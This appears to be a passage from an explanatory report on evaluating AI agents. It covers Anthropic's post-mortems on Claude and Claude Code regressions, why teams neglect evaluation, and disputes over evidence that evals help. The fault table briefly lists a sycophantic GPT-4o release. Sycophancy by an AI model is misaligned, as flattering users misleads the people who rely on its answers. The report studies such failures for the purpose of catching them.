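The remaining bug came from a rewrite of the code that selects each next word. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the date. The rewrite removed an old workaround that engineers no longer thought necessary, which exposed a fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. The fault sometimes excluded the most probable next word from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result.

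Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. The evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

An average score had little chance of revealing the routing bug in its early weeks. If a model normally passes 90% of tasks that take one request each, and every misrouted request fails, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score to 89.3%. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 28,000 tasks before the change and as many after it. A check for a particular symptom can be far more sensitive. English answers should almost never contain stray Thai characters, so a handful of cases is enough to indicate a fault.

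Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Willison notes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, which makes the company's hesitation easier to understand. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

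Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September and resolved the other two bugs with rollbacks between 2 and 12 September. It closed the incident on 17 September 2025, after the post-mortem was published, according to the status page *Model output quality*. The company added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating users' reports without reading more of their conversations than necessary.

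### The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which traces another decline to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products.

The earliest was a deliberate change. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. In evaluations, medium effort had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

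On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that it had become forgetful and repetitive.

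This bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic calls the situation that triggered it a corner case, but Willison (2026) reports in a blog post that they do most of their prompting in sessions of this kind. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, also made the bug hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

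The last change came with the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. That model tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During its investigation, the company removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

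Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible.

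Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also plans to test changes that might make the agent less intelligent for longer and release them gradually. More staff will use the exact version that customers have. The company also ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change to the session code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code in other repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

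### Why the checks failed

The post-mortems describe seven faults, and no single weakness explains them all.

| Fault | Time from release to first fix or rollback | Likely reason the checks didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | About 4 days | No evaluation measured it, and OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Evaluations were too noisy, and did not run continuously on production systems |
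| Stray characters | 8 days | No test looked for them, and they were too rare to move an average score |
| Missing most probable word | 9 or 10 days | The bug appeared only under certain server conditions |
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 days | Evaluations showed a small loss, and Anthropic accepted it |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 days | Tests missed long-idle sessions, and internal conditions differed from customers' |
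| Limits on response length | 4 days | The evaluations that Anthropic ran before release were too narrow |

Companies write post-mortems about faults that got through, so these cases can't show how many other faults the same evaluations caught. But they do show that adding tasks isn't always the solution. More tasks on the same themes would not have changed the decision about reasoning effort, because Anthropic already knew that the setting made the model somewhat less intelligent but misjudged how much users would mind. An A/B test or a gradual rollout might have corrected this mistake before everyone had the new default.

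Collecting the right data doesn't help if nobody looks at it. *I was running broken AI for 5 days*, a personal blog post by timetobuildbob, describes sessions with Claude Code between 16 and 20 April 2026. A grade that tracked whether the work got done fell significantly, but no alert was attached to it. Meanwhile, the LLM judge's score rose. The judge may have mistaken short answers for good ones, though timetobuildbob acknowledges that a change of judge around that time could also explain the result. This is one user's data, but it illustrates why the shop should set alerts on outcomes, such as correct refunds, as well as on a judge's scores.

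Differences between the test system and the live one are particularly hard to spot from inside a company. During the Codex investigation in 2025, OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that outside users had and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and took them out of service. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo reports no single large cause for the complaints.

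Even this investigation missed a fault. According to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025 changed some of the settings passed to programs that the agent started, but only in release builds on certain computers and without an obvious error message. Fitch reported the fault on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI fixed it the next day, 100 days after the release. To reduce the risk of such a fault, the shop can run its nightly regression suite on the same build, servers and settings that its customers get, replacing only the payment system and the mailbox with test versions.

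## Why teams invest too little in evaluation

No study has measured how much each cause contributes to the neglect of evaluation. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people who build agents, including Pan and colleagues' 2025 interviews with 20 teams. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents and then surveyed 80 other practitioners for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). Fifteen of their 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, so smaller firms may face other obstacles. Interviewees may also find it easier to blame the technology than their own priorities.

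### Costs now, benefits later

Anthropic observes that teams get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition, so evaluation can look like overhead that delays a release. The team does the work up front, while the benefits build up over many later changes. Anthropic started Claude Code with feedback from staff and users and added evaluations later. Anthropic bases this account on experience with its products and customers, not on measurement.

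Developers can judge a prototype by intuition because early changes have large effects, which they can see by trying a few examples. *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024) describes how changes to a prompt get smaller after the first few versions, until further work on it can feel like a waste of time. But teams get no signal when ten hand-typed questions are no longer enough, and starting evaluation late takes more work. Anthropic warns that a team that waits too long has to work out its original criteria for success from a live system.

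Incentives inside a company can make the delay worse. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that early projects compete for funding, so user studies matter only as far as they strengthen the case for the project. Another described coworkers who heard about problems late, decided to launch anyway and fix them later, and then never paid for the repairs. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that building a test environment takes a lot of work, but other people see only a dataset and a score. Each of these reports comes from one person, but together they make the explanation more credible.

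### Work with no quick test of correctness

Developers of coding agents can check an agent's work by compiling the code and running its tests, but Pan and colleagues found that most other teams have no fast, automatic way to tell whether an agent's output is correct. One team, whose agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, learns about mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Regulated fields also have little public data to test with, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling examples with the help of experts.

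Sometimes a team doesn't know what a good result would look like. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study had trouble defining what to measure or what counted as good. The problem also occurs with coding agents. Eighteen of Lyu and colleagues' 20 interviewees lacked a trustworthy signal of whether their agent's output was actually good. Existing tests may reject a solution that is better than the one they were written to check, and they reveal little about whether the code will be easy to maintain.

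The interviews support this explanation well, but some requirements are much harder to check than others. The shop can check a refund with a database query, even if it can't easily check whether the customer felt fairly treated. Difficulty therefore explains why teams have incomplete suites better than why they have none.

Some of the labour of building benchmarks for coding agents may soon disappear. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes an agent that builds them from code changes a company has already accepted, without a human label for each task. The system checks whether different models' pass rates on a new benchmark fit expectations set in advance, and people review the doubtful cases. To use this method, a shop would need a comparable record of correct work, such as refund cases that experienced staff have settled.

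### Every client's set-up is different

Companies that sell agents to other businesses often can't use one evaluation suite for every client. Pan and colleagues describe a team whose voice agent has different tools and local dialogue for each client. The team considered a standard benchmark infeasible and relied on A/B tests and clients' feedback. Another team used no automated methods and tuned its agent by hand for each client.

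Part of the neglect is older than agents, since ordinary software has a similar problem. *Towards an Optimized Benchmarking Platform for CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) notes that plenty of benchmarks exist for databases, which have standard interfaces, while developers usually have to write benchmarks for custom applications by hand. It adds that writing tests is not developers' favourite activity.

A suite takes more work when it has to be customised, but teams can often reuse more than they expect. If the shop's developers sell their refund agent to 30 other shops, each with its own refund limit and return window, they can keep the evaluation harness, the simulated customers and most of the graders, and store the limit as a setting. For each shop, a simulated customer can then request a refund exactly at the limit in one task and $40 above it in another. Each shop still needs a few tasks of its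 own for unusual rules.

Databox, whose agent Genie does the work of a data analyst, keeps a relatively small test set. A language model drafts the examples, and each must pass a review before it joins the set. Another company would struggle to use the examples because they have to match the data sources connected to Databox's test account, but tailoring them this way is less work when a model writes the drafts.

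### Human approval in place of tests

A team whose staff approve every action may feel it is already evaluating its agent. Approval protects users when the reviewer knows the subject and has time to check the evidence. Many teams also limit what the agent can do. Six of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed gave the agent read-only access, and three ran it in a sandbox or simulation. These limits make mistakes less harmful, which weakens the case for a large test suite.

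Approval becomes harder as volume grows. If one in five of the shop's 1,000 daily conversations ends in a proposed refund, and a manager needs two minutes to check each, approvals take nearly seven hours a day. With 10,000 conversations, they take 67 hours, more than eight people's work. Managers under that pressure will probably start to skim. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described this in code review, where a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000 and people had begun to give up on reading them.

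When agents have more autonomy, a person who approves their final actions can miss earlier mistakes. A manager who sees only the proposed refund may not notice that the agent chose the wrong order ten steps earlier. Approval also can't catch an action the agent fails to propose. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the return window has closed, the manager gets no refund to review.

If the shop records its managers' decisions, developers can turn each rejected refund into a test task, because an expert has already labelled it as a failure. Nobody has measured how often approval displaces testing. The explanation is an inference from two findings, that human checking is common and that few teams have a test set.

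### Missing skills and missing owners

Hasan and colleagues found far more tests of tools than of prompts, and suggest that developers prefer to test parts they can control and observe. Many developers may also accept a model's variability as a property of the system rather than something a test should catch. As support, Hasan and colleagues cite public discussions in which developers replaced the model with a mock to make their tests repeatable. But the motive is still an interpretation, because they didn't ask the people who wrote the tests they counted.

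Developers have also treated prompts more casually than code. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* describes people revising prompts by trial and error in notebooks and web playgrounds. Only some of them used Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. A developer who hasn't kept the old prompt can't compare it with the new one. This seems to be changing, at least among companies that build coding agents. By 2026, some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees kept prompts under version control alongside the code, and one team had written tests for them.

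The lack of an owner is the best-measured of these causes. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products between December 2025 and January 2026.

| Who tests the product | Companies |
|---|---|
| Developers, as a side task | 19 (70.4%) |
| Dedicated testers | 5 (18.5%) |
| Nobody before release; the company relies on users' feedback | 3 (11.1%) |

Seven of the companies had no explicit evaluation criteria. After changing a model or prompt, 17 had low confidence that the new version was better, and two had no confidence.

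All 27 companies had links to one startup accelerator, and Lu and colleagues invited 23 others that didn't respond. Even if the sample were random, the true share of companies that leave testing to developers as a side task could be from 52% to 84%. Young companies also have few specialists of any kind. The published results don't show whether companies with dedicated testers were more confident, so the survey can't prove that appointing an owner improves evaluation.

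In larger organisations, it may be unclear who has to act on a score. One practitioner in van der Maden and colleagues' study worked on a product scored for "groundedness", or how well the customer's documents supported its answers. The practitioner asked whether the company would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, and nobody answered. The practitioner's colleagues had chosen groundedness partly because they objected to it less than to other measures.

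### New models, old tests

A team that expects to replace its model and harness within months may see little point in writing tests for them. Pan and colleagues report that prompts, harnesses and evaluations become tied to one model's behaviour, and that some teams keep old models running because new ones break their workflows. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees had seen rules and fallbacks designed for weaker models hold back stronger ones. Another said that public benchmarks stopped being a useful reference within about three months, because developers optimised for them.

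That last complaint applies much less to a private suite, which outsiders can't optimise for. Tasks graded on outcomes also tend to stay useful longer than those that require fixed steps. Frequent model changes are a poor reason to skip evaluation, because they give a team more upgrades to check.

### Scores that nobody can use

Some teams try evaluation and lose faith in it. In van der Maden and colleagues' study, 17 of the 19 practitioners struggled to turn results into improvements. One gave the example of a score of 4.6 out of ten, with no indication of whether the prompt, the model, the document search or a combination of them was at fault. Generic metrics made the problem worse, and one practitioner described standard benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for the product.

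Teams also learn to ignore unreliable scores. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees ran the same model and harness twice, got different scores and concluded that the regression test was broken. A team may be just as disappointed in its scores when its agent does well in simulation but poorly in production, as Lyft's did, or when nobody has compared its LLM judge's verdicts with people's.

Van der Maden and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks, so they may have missed teams that had abandoned formal evaluation. The complaint is common even among people who were trying to make evaluation work.

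Teams can partly solve this problem by collecting results that show what to fix. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest asking experts why an output is bad, and changing one thing at a time so that the team can see the effect of each change. One practitioner's team linked every test to a product requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product didn't meet. Similarly, a finding from the shop's error analysis, such as "Agent refunded the whole order when only one item was damaged", gives a developer a specific error to investigate.

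### What evaluation would cost the shop

One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees thought it too expensive to run a regression test after every code change. Coding tasks can be much longer than refund conversations, and *AgentLens* (2026) describes a coding benchmark that runs nightly, weekly or on demand.

The estimate below covers the shop's 50-task regression suite. The price of a judge's verdict comes from a benchmark that Hasan and colleagues cite, in which a leading reasoning model cost nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations. The other figures are assumptions.

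| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the environment, tasks and graders | 200 hours at $75 an hour | $15,000 once |
| Running the agent and simulated customer | 3,000 trials a month at 10 cents each | $300 a month |
| LLM judges | Three verdicts per trial at 7.9 cents each | $710 a month |
| Reading transcripts and repairing tasks | 30 hours a month at $75 an hour | $2,250 a month |

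The 3,000 trials consist of 1,500 in nightly runs, 1,000 before four releases, and 500 to check individual changes. Staff time makes up more than two-thirds of the $3,260 monthly total. A judge at a tenth of the price would save only about $640, though the saving would matter more to a team that runs many more trials.

The shop can compare these costs with its losses from the agent's mistakes. In the error analysis, the failures in 100 conversations cost an estimated $667. At 1,000 conversations a day, that comes to about $200,000 a month. If evaluation helps developers prevent a tenth of those losses, the shop saves $20,000 a month and recovers the cost of building the suite in about a month.

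A shop with ten conversations a day would lose only about $2,000 a month to the same kinds of failure. Preventing all of them would save less than the $3,260 it costs to run and maintain this suite, so a much smaller one would make more sense.

### When a small suite is enough

A practitioner in van der Maden and colleagues' study argued that an evaluation strategy should be "proportional to what is at stake". The shop might also have a tool that drafts emails to suppliers for one employee, who reads and edits every draft, so a bad one wastes only a minute. A dozen examples, rerun whenever the model changes, may be all the evaluation this tool needs.

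That choice is reasonable only while mistakes do little harm and the employee reads the drafts and can recognise a bad one. If the shop later lets the tool send emails by itself, it should reconsider. Writing these conditions down when it chooses the small suite would make it more likely to notice when one of them changes.

Other teams skip evaluation despite knowing that the stakes are high, which is neglect. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that everyone knows running agents without safeguards is dangerous, but that teams do it for efficiency and handle problems when they occur. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, reports a spate of calls with organisations that had launched an agent without testing it. These are anecdotes, and Forrester sells advice on the subject. It suggests that, at a minimum, somebody should use every feature before customers do. That is hard to object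 to, though Forrester warns that it catches only the most obvious faults.

### Giving evaluation an owner

In the most effective arrangement Anthropic tried, dedicated teams ran the infrastructure, while product teams and experts wrote most of the tasks and ran most of the tests. Product teams then don't each have to build their own harness, and the people who know the customers define success. Anthropic also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks with the help of a coding agent.

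Lyu and colleagues found similar divisions of labour. At one interviewee's company, a research team helps product teams build benchmarks, and at another, a data-science team runs evaluations after every deployment. Neither they nor Anthropic compared the results with those of other arrangements.

DeVries reports more dramatic figures from Toyota, where deploying an agent took six engineers six months before the company built a shared platform and one engineer four days afterwards. The figures are second-hand, and the platform also provides common security and architecture standards, so not all of the improvement is due to evaluation. Still, the figures suggest that teams waste a lot of work when each builds its own infrastructure. A company with a single agent hardly needs a dedicated team, but it can put one person in charge of the evaluation suite and set aside time for the work.

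Having experts write evaluation tasks can make it easier to judge correctness. At Chime, compliance staff now help write the evaluations. Before, a late objection from the legal team used to send developers back to the start of the development cycle. DeVries gives no figures for how many objections or violations this prevents. Many teams already have access to suitable experts, since 15 of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study worked with experts during development. But these teams often lack a routine for turning an expert's objection into a task.

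Teams can also write evaluation into their definition of done, the conditions that work has to meet before the team calls it finished. Developers then evaluate the agent as part of each feature, and nobody has to argue for a separate project. When the shop changes a refund rule, for example, the change could count as finished only if the regression suite contains a task where the new rule applies and one where it doesn't, and the agent passes the suite. Someone should also decide beforehand which result would stop the release.

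The evidence for this remedy is mostly opinion. A practitioner in van der Maden and colleagues' study said that evaluation tools need to be in place before a team starts building features, and the practitioner's team reported saving weeks by keeping records of its evaluations. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, 75% of respondents rated it effective to decide how to verify work before assigning it to an agent. These ratings are not measured results, and more than two-thirds of the respondents came from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies.

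Developers can also treat a requirement like this as a formality and add easy tasks just to finish their work. When a change is supposed to alter what the agent does, a reviewer can guard against this by asking to see each new task fail on the old version of the agent.

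## Whether evaluation is the most overlooked part of building agents

Several people with long experience of AI products consider evaluation the most important part of the work. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, Andrew Ng calls disciplined evaluation and error analysis the "single biggest predictor" of how fast a team progresses on an agent. Hamel Husain, in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, advises developers to spend most of their time making their evaluation more robust. In a passage that Willison quotes, Husain writes that unsuccessful products built on language models "almost always share a common root cause", a lack of robust evaluation. Willison (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, calls a robust approach to evaluation the "single most important distinguishing factor" between reliable systems and those whose developers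 just hope for the best.

According to Anthropic, evaluation could have such a large effect because a team without it waits for complaints, reproduces each problem by hand, fixes it and hopes that nothing else broke. Writing evaluations also makes a team decide what its agent should do in unusual cases, where two engineers can interpret the same specification differently. The shop, for example, had to decide whether its agent may pay part of a $140 refund.

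Calling evaluation the most overlooked part of building agents means claiming that it matters a great deal, that teams neglect it, and that they neglect it more than any other part. Ng, Husain and Anthropic mostly argue that it matters. Ng also says that error analysis is underappreciated compared with the latest tools, but the same could be true of many other things.

### The 2025 dispute

In September 2025, developers and founders argued on X about whether AI products need evaluations. The best-known counterexample was Claude Code, which people cited as a leading agent built without them. In *Evals are the new PRD*, Aakash recalls hearing from someone who had been pushing for evaluations at work and whose boss was now asking about Claude Code.

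Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team had made a narrower claim in May, in an interview for Latent Space's *Claude Code*. The team had compared ways for the agent to search a codebase, and letting it run ordinary text searches beat the alternatives "by a lot". Cherny said this judgement came from some internal benchmarks but "mostly vibes". Text search also meant the team didn't have to keep an index up to date and secure. When one option seems much better and has other advantages too, a precise score is unlikely to change the decision, but the team couldn't necessarily judge every later change this way.

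Alex Reibman, whose company AgentOps had raised money to sell evaluation tools, made the most forceful attack on evaluation. *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't* argues that most AI teams need "logging, QA [quality assurance], and taste" instead. Reibman says that off-the-shelf scores for relevance or toxicity don't measure what matters in a particular product, and that a vendor can't supply the expertise a team lacks. A friend at an AI voice company told Reibman that evaluation was a priority there, but too central to the product to buy from anyone.

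Reibman objects mainly to buying evaluations, not to doing them, since Reibman's own example of good practice is an evaluation. A consumer goods company wanted to know whether simulated people could replace human survey panels. Reibman's method is to ask both groups the same questions and use a standard statistical test to compare their answers, which needs only free software or a spreadsheet.

*Eval Theatre* (Steve, 2026) describes a case that supports Reibman's point about expertise. Teresa Torres built an AI coach for people who interview customers, and it kept suggesting questions that were too general. Most engineers would probably have used an LLM judge to detect these questions. Torres knew that words such as "usually" and "typically" were signs of an overly general question, and a short code check for them caught nearly all the questions that a human reviewer caught.

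Critics also complained that evaluations go out of date. *The Return of the Eval* describes teams that spent weeks labelling examples by hand, and then a better model eliminated the failures overnight. That work was wasted if the team never needed the examples again. But a new model can fail at things the old one did well, as Xu and Wu found with successive OpenAI models, and a team needs its old tests to notice these failures.

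Part of the dispute was between sellers of competing products. Ben's Bites' *any model in your cli* listed some of the posts beside what each author's company sold. Li and Goyal's *A/B testing can't keep up with AI* (2025) called A/B testing "no longer sufficient". Goyal runs Braintrust, which sells evaluation tools. Raindrop, which sells monitoring for live agents, replied that evaluations weren't enough, but said it needed them to change its own product without breaking it.

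The two methods work well together. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using evaluations early and often to find the most promising versions, then running an A/B test to check that real users respond as predicted. The shop could test ten versions of its instructions on prepared tasks and try only the best one on customers.

### What counts as evaluation

Shreya Shankar, who teaches evaluation with Husain, responded on Lenny's Podcast (2025) to the dispute. Shankar thinks that many opponents define evaluation too narrowly, or had a bad experience with an LLM judge that nobody had checked against human judgments. Shankar argues that Claude Code's developers rely on coding tests their colleagues had already run on the underlying models, and that they also evaluate the product by using it themselves and probably by tracking how others use it. Shankar admits not knowing what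 the team does, but would bet money that it does some evaluation.

Husain adds that coding agents are a special case, because their developers are experts in the task and use the product all day. But Husain warns that many teams claim to rely on using their own product without using it intensively enough to find its faults. Chaves, in *Are evals dead?*, gives further reasons why teams can build coding agents with fewer written tests. AI companies can train models on code very effectively, because a program can check whether code works. Users also report problems quickly, and a mistake usually does little harm because the developer sees it and corrects it.

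Few of these advantages apply to the shop, whose developers don't regularly use its refund agent. Goyal told Aakash that a team needs more structure the further the people who build a product are from those who use it. Braintrust benefits from that advice, but the advice fits the refund agent well.

Shankar's definition makes it easier to argue that evaluation is important, but much harder to show that teams neglect it. If using a product and noticing its faults counts as evaluation, nearly every successful team has done it, but hardly any team neglects it. If evaluation means giving an agent a task and judging the result by a stated rule, many teams do neglect it, but some have built successful products with little of it. It would be inconsistent to use the broad meaning to argue that evaluation is essential and the narrow one to argue that it is rare.

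### Claude Code, Descript and Bolt

Anthropic describes three products whose teams began formal evaluation at different stages. Claude Code's developers started with informal feedback, then added evaluations for narrow qualities, such as brevity and file editing, and later for more complex behaviour, such as over-engineering.

By July 2026, the Claude Code team was using both methods, according to Willison's interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). New features went to Anthropic's staff first, and the team released a feature only if enough of them kept using it. New models had to pass a set of evaluations. The team also ranked users' complaints about the agent's behaviour and wrote evaluations for them, starting with the most important. One complaint was that the agent would finish two of five parts and ask whether to continue.

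Willison asked whether the team could be completely sure that a change to the agent's instructions had improved its work. Cat Wu, who works on the product, answered, "We don't have complete confidence." The team had good reason for caution, since neither staff use nor evaluations had stopped three harmful changes from reaching customers in the spring of 2026.

Descript's team built evaluations for its video-editing agent around three requirements: the agent shouldn't break anything, it should do what the user asked, and it should do it well. People graded the results at first. LLM judges later took over, using criteria from the product team, and people periodically check the judges. Reibman uses video editing as an example of work that is hard to evaluate because professional editors disagree about quality. Descript's approach suggests a partial answer, since editors can probably agree on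 whether the agent deleted the wrong scene even if they disagree about whether a cut is elegant.

Bolt, which makes an agent that builds apps, already had many users when it began building evaluations. In three months, its team built a system that runs the agent, checks its code with static analysis, uses other agents to test the finished apps in a browser, and uses LLM judges to assess whether the agent followed instructions.

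The teams behind Bolt and Claude Code built popular agents before they had formal evaluation suites. Both later decided that a suite was worth the effort, which fits the idea that informal checks work less well as a product grows. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* gives the example of a support bot that handles 5,000 conversations a day and succeeds in 95% of them, which still leaves 250 failures a day. Its developers won't notice most of those failures by trying the bot themselves.

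But Anthropic chose these examples for a guide that recommends evaluation, and the guide doesn't report how much any of the products improved. It also includes no example of a team that built a suite and gave it up, or of one that kept growing without a suite.

### Whether evaluation makes teams more successful

Husain's observation about unsuccessful products has a similar problem. He is a consultant, and teams that do well without evaluation have less reason to hire him. Even in a representative sample, a weakness can be common among failures without causing them. If 80% of all new AI products lack robust evaluation and evaluation makes no difference, about 80% of the failures will lack it too. Ng's claim is about prediction, and it could be true even if evaluation had little effect, because a team that is disciplined about evaluation is probably disciplined about other things.

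*State of AI Agents* (Databricks, 2026) is the source of the most widely repeated figure, that companies using evaluation tools get nearly six times more AI projects into production. Databricks sells a data and AI platform, and the report uses that platform's usage records from more than 20,000 organisations, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. It doesn't define "project" or mention any adjustment for company size.

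Company size alone could produce a gap this large. In the invented example below, every company gets half of its projects into production, whether or not it evaluates them.

| Type of company | Number of companies | Projects in production at each | Companies that use evaluation tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 12 of 24 | 80 |
| Small | 1,000 | 1 of 2 | 60 |

The 140 companies with evaluation tools average 7.3 projects in production, about six times the average of 1.2 among the other 960, even though evaluation has no effect. The gap is a selection effect, because the companies that chose to use evaluation tools were already different from the rest.

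Success may also lead to evaluation instead of the other way round. A company with a live agent has more reason to start evaluating because it has real failures to study and more to lose from them. The same Databricks report found that companies using its governance tools, which control access and spending, put over 12 times more projects into production. Wiley, a Databricks executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations start to worry about governance once they have built enough "that it starts to get nerve-wracking". By this account, the projects came first, and the same could easily be true of evaluation.

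The figure has also changed in retelling. Chedal's *Evaluation-Led Agent Development*, citing another company's summary, gives it as "nearly 6× higher production success rates". A success rate is the share of projects that succeed, which is 50% for every company in the example above. Success rates also could not differ sixfold if companies without evaluation tools got more than about 17% of their projects into production.

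Inngest's *AI in Production* (2026) reports a survey of 130 engineers. Only 19% of teams running AI in production were very confident that their systems could handle two or three times the load. Inngest found that confidence went together with certain combinations of practices, including evaluation plus durable execution, which saves a workflow's progress so that it can resume after a failure. Inngest sells durable execution software.

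The survey is too small to support strong conclusions. Some of the 130 respondents didn't run AI in production, so fewer than 25 can have been very confident, and splitting them by combinations of practices leaves smaller groups still. Confidence about load is also weak evidence that an agent's work is correct. None of the respondents at organisations with more than 500 engineers were very confident. They may have worse systems, or they may know more about what can go wrong. Evaluation could also lower a team's confidence by revealing faults.

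*The Return of the Eval* comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Its author's team built an evaluation harness for a client, Barndoor AI, and found that Claude often tried three or four wrong approaches before it updated a document in Google Drive. After the team used the harness's results to improve the instructions given to agents, precision with ChatGPT rose by more than 20 points to 88%. This shows how evaluation can help, but the author does such work for clients, and the score comes from the team's own test set. If the team tuned the instructions on the same cases, the gain on new ones may be smaller.

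Almost everyone in this debate has something to sell. Ng, Husain and Shankar teach courses, and Databricks, Braintrust and Chaves's company LangWatch sell evaluation tools. This affects which results get published, because a company that sells evaluation tools has little reason to publicise a finding that such tools made no difference. It doesn't make the sellers wrong, since people who believe in evaluation will naturally want to sell it. Reibman's criticism deserves some extra weight because it could hurt AgentOps's sales, although a provocative post also attracts attention.

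### What a better study would compare

A convincing study would compare teams that differ only in how much they evaluate. For example, a company with 40 teams building agents could choose 20 at random and give each an extra engineer to work on evaluation for a year. The other 20 should also get an extra engineer, for any work except evaluation, so that the study doesn't measure the benefit of extra staff. The comparison would also test whether evaluation is a better use of an engineer's time than the work teams would otherwise choose.

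People outside the teams should then grade all 40 agents on tasks that no team has seen, and count harmful mistakes, rollbacks and the days each team needs to adopt a new model. The number of projects in production would be a poor measure, because a good evaluation sometimes shows that a project shouldn't launch, and Databricks's figure would count that as a failure.

Even this study would reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how much teams normally differ). Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation would take about 63 teams per group. A cheaper option would be to follow projects from the start at companies of similar size, record when each project begins evaluation, and compare the share that reach production and are still running a year later. Selection effects could still distort the result, but much less than they can distort Databricks's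 figure.

### Whether teams neglect other work more

The evidence that teams neglect evaluation is better than the evidence about its effects, but it may already be out of date. After reading about the subject over the summer of 2026, Steve concluded that few serious AI products now lack an evaluation suite. Steve gives no count, however, and in LangChain's survey from late 2025, 22.8% of respondents with live agents did no evaluation. Steve sees a newer problem in suites that never affect a decision, and suggests a quick way to find them by reintroducing a fault the team has already fixed and checking whether the score changes.

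By simple counts, some other kinds of testing are rarer than evaluation. About half of the popular open-source agents that Dai and colleagues examined had some form of evaluation, but only 5% had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Conventional tests are common but can be shallow, as Xiong and colleagues found for code that depends on the model's output.

Permission controls are less settled than evaluation in some ways, but they are not obviously less common. Limits on permissions were a common safeguard in Amplify's 2026 survey, but a team can have a limit without knowing whether it works. Chedal recommends setting a deliberately low spending cap and checking that the agent stops when it reaches the cap, because many systems send an alert but let the agent continue.

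It is hard to call observability overlooked, because 94% of LangChain's respondents with live agents had some form of it. The engineers Inngest surveyed still named it most often as an unsolved problem, ahead of evaluation and output quality, perhaps because they use it every day.

A low count doesn't prove neglect either, since not every agent is exposed to prompt injection. The categories also overlap, since an adversarial test is an evaluation with a hostile customer. If such tests count as evaluation, their rarity is evidence that teams neglect evaluation; otherwise, it is evidence that teams neglect adversarial testing even more than evaluation.

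For a single team, it is more useful to compare how much harm a day's work in each area would prevent. Making the shop's refund tool add up all the refunds on an order would probably take less than a day. It would stop the split payments, which accounted for $160 of the $667 in losses found in the error analysis. It would not prevent the $240 lost on refunds of whole orders, because each was within the limit. It may therefore make sense to spend the first day on permissions, but the shop learned about both problems by reading transcripts.
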